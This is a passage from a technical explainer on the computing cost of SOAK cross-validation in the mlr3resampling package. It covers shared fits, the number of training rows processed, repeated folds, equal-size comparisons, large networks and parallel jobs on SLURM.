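Two fits on the same rows give the same model only if the tuning and the random seed are also the same. If the inner folds differ, tuning may result in a different penalty. A neural network that starts from different random weights will make different predictions. An analyst might also tune the All model separately for each test subset, using only validation rows from that subset, which would produce different All models.

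According to mlr3resampling's *NEWS* (2026), the function that sets up a run has used the same seed before every training by default since April 2026, whereas it previously set no seed. The repeated fits are a waste of time unless the seeds differ, in which case they give some idea of how much the error depends on chance in training.

The package still runs each split as a separate job, so it doesn't share fits between splits. With three or more subsets, the options in Hocking's manual should let a user avoid all the repeated fits by doing two runs. The first run fits only the Same and Other models. The second is ordinary K-fold cross-validation on the combined data, using the same column of fold numbers and saving the predictions. Averaging the second run's losses within each subset gives the All errors.

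### Counting training rows

The number of fits is a poor guide to computing time when the training sets differ in size. Within one fold, each available row appears once across the Same training sets, $S-1$ times across the Other sets, and $S$ times across the All sets. SOAK therefore processes $2S$ times as many training rows as ordinary K-fold cross-validation, regardless of the subsets' relative sizes. Sharing fits reduces this to $S+1$ times as many, or twice as many if there are only two subsets. For four subsets, sharing reduces the number of fits by a quarter but the number of rows processed by three-eighths, because the repeated All fits are the largest.

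In Hocking and colleagues' study, the sonar data account for 8% of the splits but 85% of the training rows. The amount of data also depends on the number of inputs per row. STL10 has only 0.2% of the training rows, but each has 27,648 inputs, compared with 81 for a sonar pixel, so its training rows contain about four-fifths as many numbers as the sonar rows.

How much longer SOAK takes than ordinary cross-validation depends on how training time grows with the number of rows. For four subsets of equal size, the multiples are:

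| Training time | Every split fitted separately | Shared fits |
|---|---|---|
| The same for any number of rows | 12 | 9 |
| Proportional to rows | 8 | 5 |
| Proportional to rows squared | 6.5 | 3.5 |

The multiple is smallest for the algorithm that slows down most on large data, because the Same and Other models train on only some of the rows. But such an algorithm takes much longer to run when new subsets add rows. Going from four subsets of 1,000 rows each to eight doubles the number of fits and quadruples the number of training rows summed over all fits. If training time grows with the square of the number of rows, the whole run takes almost nine times as long.

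### Cheaper and dearer designs

Leave-one-subset-out needs only $S$ fits. At the other end, an analyst could train on each subset separately and test on every subset, as Torralba and Efros did with photographs. With $K$ folds, this gives $S^2K$ splits. The numbers for ten folds are:

| Design | Splits, 4 subsets | Distinct fits | Splits, 20 subsets | Distinct fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary K-fold | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
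| Leave-one-subset-out | 4 | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| SOAK | 120 | 90 | 600 | 410 |
| Every pair of subsets | 160 | 40 | 4,000 | 200 |

The table of pairs takes a lot of computation only if the software refits the model for every cell. A model trained on the Bouie without fold 1 can predict the fold 1 rows of all four rivers, so $SK$ fits are enough, and in total they use no more training rows than ordinary K-fold cross-validation. The pairs would show whether the Bouie is a good source of training data for the Leaf, which lies in the same watershed. They wouldn't show how well a model trained on several rivers at once predicts, so they can't replace the Other and All models.

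Hocking and colleagues list a search for the best combination of training subsets as future work, and suggest using submodular optimisation. This is a family of methods for choosing a good set when each addition brings a smaller gain than the last. Four subsets have 15 combinations, so trying them all with ten folds takes 150 fits. Twenty subsets have more than a million combinations, each of which would need a fit in every fold. As with any tuning, the analyst would have to choose the combination using only the training data.

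### Repeating the run with new folds

Some of the variation in a cross-validation estimate comes from the random assignment of rows to folds. Averaging several runs with new folds reduces this part. For $R$ repetitions, O'Connell and Speiser show that

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat R) = V_{\text{sampling}} + \frac{V_{\text{split}}}{R},$$

where $V_{\text{sampling}}$ comes from having only this sample of rows and $V_{\text{split}}$ from the random folds. Suppose the two parts are 0.30 and 0.06 squared percentage points. One run then has a standard error of 0.60 points. Ten runs have a standard error of 0.55, and no number of runs can bring it below 0.548. For four subsets and ten folds, that small gain takes 1,200 splits instead of 120.

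Repeating cross-validation with new folds can also create false confidence. In the earlier invented example, ten fold differences with a mean of 2 points gave $t = 3.46$. Ten repetitions with the same mean and spread would give 100 differences, and an ordinary t-test on them would give $t = 10.9$, even though the data would contain no new rows or subsets. It is safer to average each row's loss difference over the repetitions and calculate the interval from those averages.

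For losses averaged over rows, O'Connell and Speiser find that one run with more folds is usually better than repeated runs with fewer folds when the total number of fits is fixed. This finding requires, among other conditions, that the sampling variance doesn't rise as training sets grow. It is only a rough guide for SOAK.

AUROC is an exception, because more folds leave fewer pairs of positive and negative cases to compare. In one simulation, five folds gave a less variable AUROC than ten at all three sample sizes. Another remedy is to split the positive and negative cases into folds separately and hold out every combination of the two. This compares every pair once, but ten folds of each class require 100 fits per training set instead of 10.

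When groups determine the folds, it can be impossible to repeat cross-validation with different folds. For example, if each speaker in the vowel test set forms a separate fold, only one division is possible.

### The cost of equal training sizes

The equal-size comparison adds two fits on reduced training sets for each test subset and fold, bringing the total to five. This gives $5SK$ splits overall, or 200 for four subsets and ten folds. Versions of mlr3resampling before April 2026 ran six fits per test subset and fold, including one at an intermediate size that the test didn't use. If the four subsets are equal in size, the added fits increase the number of training rows by only a quarter, because their training sets are small.

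Extra random draws add more runs than necessary. Hocking's manual defines the splits as all combinations of test subset, fold, training set, size and seed, so five seeds would give 1,000 splits. Only the reduced training sets change between draws, so the full-size models can be run once and the reduced ones five times, which takes 520 splits.

An analyst can also request smaller training sets to plot error against training-set size. Each additional size adds three fits per test subset and fold. By default, each size is half the previous one, so all the smaller sizes together use fewer rows than refitting the three models once at the largest common size.

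### When one fit takes a day

Hocking and colleagues say that SOAK suits data for which there is enough time to run K-fold cross-validation, which may rule out deep neural networks with many parameters. Their own convolutional network was small, but with up to 200 passes in each search for the best training time, its 60 splits still required between 0.5 and 1.5 billion image presentations. Each search used one held-out half to choose the number of passes, so a single random division determines when training stops. Using ten-fold cross-validation instead would have made the search take 18 times as much computing.

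Suppose a larger network takes one day to train on all the data, in proportion to the number of rows. For four subsets, the total training time in days is:

| Models fitted | Ten folds, separate fits | Ten folds, shared fits | Three folds, shared fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same, Other and All | 72 | 45 | 10 |
| Same and Other | 36 | 36 | 8 |
| Same and All | 45 | 18 | 4 |

**Using fewer folds** saves the most training time, but with three folds each model learns from two-thirds of the rows instead of nine-tenths. That can change the conclusion about pooling. In the earlier example with two slightly different means, pooling helped with fewer than 50 training rows per person. If each person has 60 rows, ten folds leave 54 for training, and the analyst correctly finds that pooling does harm. Three folds leave only 40, so pooling appears to help. The t-test also becomes much weaker, because the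 critical value rises from 2.26 to 4.30. Using the loss on every row instead of one value per fold avoids that problem. An analyst can also stop after one of the ten folds, which takes 4.5 days of training, and compare the models on that fold's rows. The result then depends on one draw of the training data and a tenth of the possible test rows.

Since 2025, the package has let users choose which models to fit, so they can run only the comparison they need. Someone who has labels from every hospital and only wants to know whether to pool them can skip the Other models, but won't find out how well a model would predict at a hospital without labels. Without the All models, users can still measure transfer but can't tell whether local and outside data work better together.

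**A simple classifier on frozen features.** A large network can process each row once, and a simple classifier can then learn from the stored outputs. Fomin did this for malicious prompts, using language models with up to 27 billion parameters. With logistic regression, each leave-one-source-out fit took minutes, while Fomin warns that fine-tuning a language model for every source could be prohibitive. A full SOAK run on 17 sources with five folds would need only 175 distinct fits of the classifier, although most of those sources can't have a useful Same model.

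The result applies to the frozen features and the simple classifier. A fine-tuned network may transfer better or worse, just as the linear model and the convolutional network gave different results on the digits. The features must come from a network that hasn't learned from the test labels, or the Other model will have indirect access to them.

For a language model with 70 billion parameters, Fomin reports an AUROC of 0.910 on left-out sources, but no matching score from pooled cross-validation because of the computation required. This result therefore can't be compared with a pooled score, as the smaller models' results can.

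### Parallel jobs

The splits don't depend on each other, so they can all run at once. With the one-day network and 120 processors, the 72 days of training would finish in 0.9 days, the time for one All fit. Sharing fits would reduce the processor time to 45 days but would not shorten the wait. Refitting the same model is therefore reasonable when processors are free, but not when the analyst pays for them by the hour.

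In mlr3resampling, this takes three steps:

1. `proj_grid` writes a table with one row per split.
2. `proj_submit` sends the work to a cluster that uses the SLURM job scheduler, or `proj_compute_all` runs it on the user's own computer.
3. `proj_fread` reads the combined results.

Before the second step, `proj_test` runs one split per algorithm and data set on a much smaller sample. This catches errors with little computation, but the timings are a poor guide to how long the full run will take. Each finished split has its own file, so an interrupted run can continue with the splits that remain.

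Splits can take very different amounts of time. For forest fire 306, the All model learns from 13 times as many pixels as the Same model. On a cluster, the package lets each worker process a variable number of splits, so a worker with short jobs can do more of them. Users can also set the job order, and putting the All fits first reduces the risk of waiting for one long job at the end.

Parallel work needs more memory, because each worker holds its own copy of the data. At eight bytes per number, STL10 takes up 2.9 GB before training starts. `proj_submit` requests 1 GB by default, so a run on data of that size needs to request more.
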